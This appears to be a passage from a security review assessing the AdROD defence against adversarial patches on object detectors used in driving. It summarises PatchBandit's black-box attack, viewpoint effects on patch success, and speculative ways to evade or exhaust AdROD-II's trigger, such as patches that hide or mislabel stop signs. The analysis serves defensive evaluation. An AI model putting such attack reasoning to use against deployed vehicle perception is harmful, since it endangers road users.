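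Some attackers can see only a detector's outputs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchBandit, an attack that repeatedly alters a patch and keeps the changes that lower the detector's confidence. It also chooses where to place the patch, and enlarges it only when progress stops. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the confidence of the image's top class by at least 0.25 and to no more than 0.10.

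PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and less than 1% for Faster R-CNN. The median number of queries for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in the main results but 49 elsewhere in the paper.

These detectors were fixed. On a changing network, the confidence also varies from one query to the next, even when the patch stays the same. If altering the patch lowers the average confidence by 0.02, but the confidence varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker would need about 200 queries of each version of the patch to detect the improvement reliably. At AdROD-I's speed on the Xavier, 200 queries take 37 seconds, so the changing weights would slow this attack considerably but not prevent it.

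PatchBandit also makes a separate patch for each image. A small trial with printed patches found some transfer to new objects and viewpoints, but a patch on a road sign has to keep working as a car approaches.

### How viewpoint limits the attacker

Yuan and Zhang measured how much the viewpoint matters by attaching printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object and counted how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of all the photographs.

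| Distance | Less than 15° from head-on | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

Success generally fell with distance, and at close range it almost disappeared at steep angles. The 66.9% at one to three metres does not fit this pattern, so angle alone does not determine the result.

In digital reconstructions of 28 driving scenes, patches meant to hide traffic signs from a detector lost their effect faster as the camera moved than patches in scenes centred on a single object. Moving the camera one way could weaken a patch much more than moving it the same distance the other way, because cars see roadside signs from one side. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR missed the sign from different ranges of viewpoints.

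Yuan and Zhang also compared ways of making patches more robust. Only optimising over changes in position, angle and size greatly widened the range of views from which a patch worked. Penalties for unprintable colours or rough textures made little difference.

An attacker on AdROD therefore has to find a single pattern that works across many views and many detectors. This somewhat supports the view that the task is hard. But changes in viewpoint help an undefended detector too. The patches in AdROD's tests were also less limited by distance than most, because the attacker optimised them for the sizes at which signs appear in real driving.

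### Attacks on AdROD-II's trigger

AdROD-II uses the same generated detectors as AdROD-I, but runs them only after a tracked object suddenly vanishes. An attacker who keeps this trigger from firing has to fool only the fixed base detector. Wu and colleagues report no adaptive attack on AdROD-II.

A patch that hides the sign from the moment it comes into view never fires the trigger, so AdROD-II would have to rely on the periodic ensemble checks that Wu and colleagues suggest. If it ran AdROD-I's procedure once every 20 frames, the average computing time would rise from 1.03λ to about 1.63λ. At 20 frames per second, a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 metres between checks. Without a track, the checks also could not use a predicted position to reject false alarms, which is one of AdROD-II's advantages.

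The trigger also ignores objects whose boxes shrink before they disappear, so an attacker might design a patch that shrinks the sign's box before hiding the sign. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would probably be harder than just hiding the sign, because the patch would have to control the size of the box over several frames as the car approached.

Some patches can change their effect as a camera approaches. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed printed pattern that stays harmless until a visual cue appears, such as coloured light on the patch or an object beside it. With different cues, the same patch can make the network miss a sign or mislabel it.

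If such a patch hid a sign after the car had started tracking it, AdROD-II should detect the sudden loss. In the simulated driving tests, the car would probably already have confirmed the sign and begun to brake. A patch that changed the sign's label might be more dangerous, because it might not set off the trigger. Jiang and colleagues did not test their patches on AdROD, so these are only predictions from its rules.

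An attacker might instead set off the trigger on purpose to use up computing time, perhaps with a pattern that makes the base detector briefly report an object and then lose it. With no real object to recover, AdROD-II would run all ten generated detectors on each frame and become about as slow as AdROD-I. It would eventually switch the ensemble off, but repeated false objects could start it again. AdROD-II missed more simulated stops at 40 km/h when its detections updated slowly, so this attack could also help to hide a real sign. Limiting the time spent on each lost object would reduce this risk, but would also give the ensemble less time to recover real signs.

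AdROD is not designed to stop attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. Both modes normally pass on what the base detector reports, so an attacker who makes it report a false stop sign can ignore the random numbers. AdROD-I may make the problem worse, because it accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5 from any one of its ten generated detectors.
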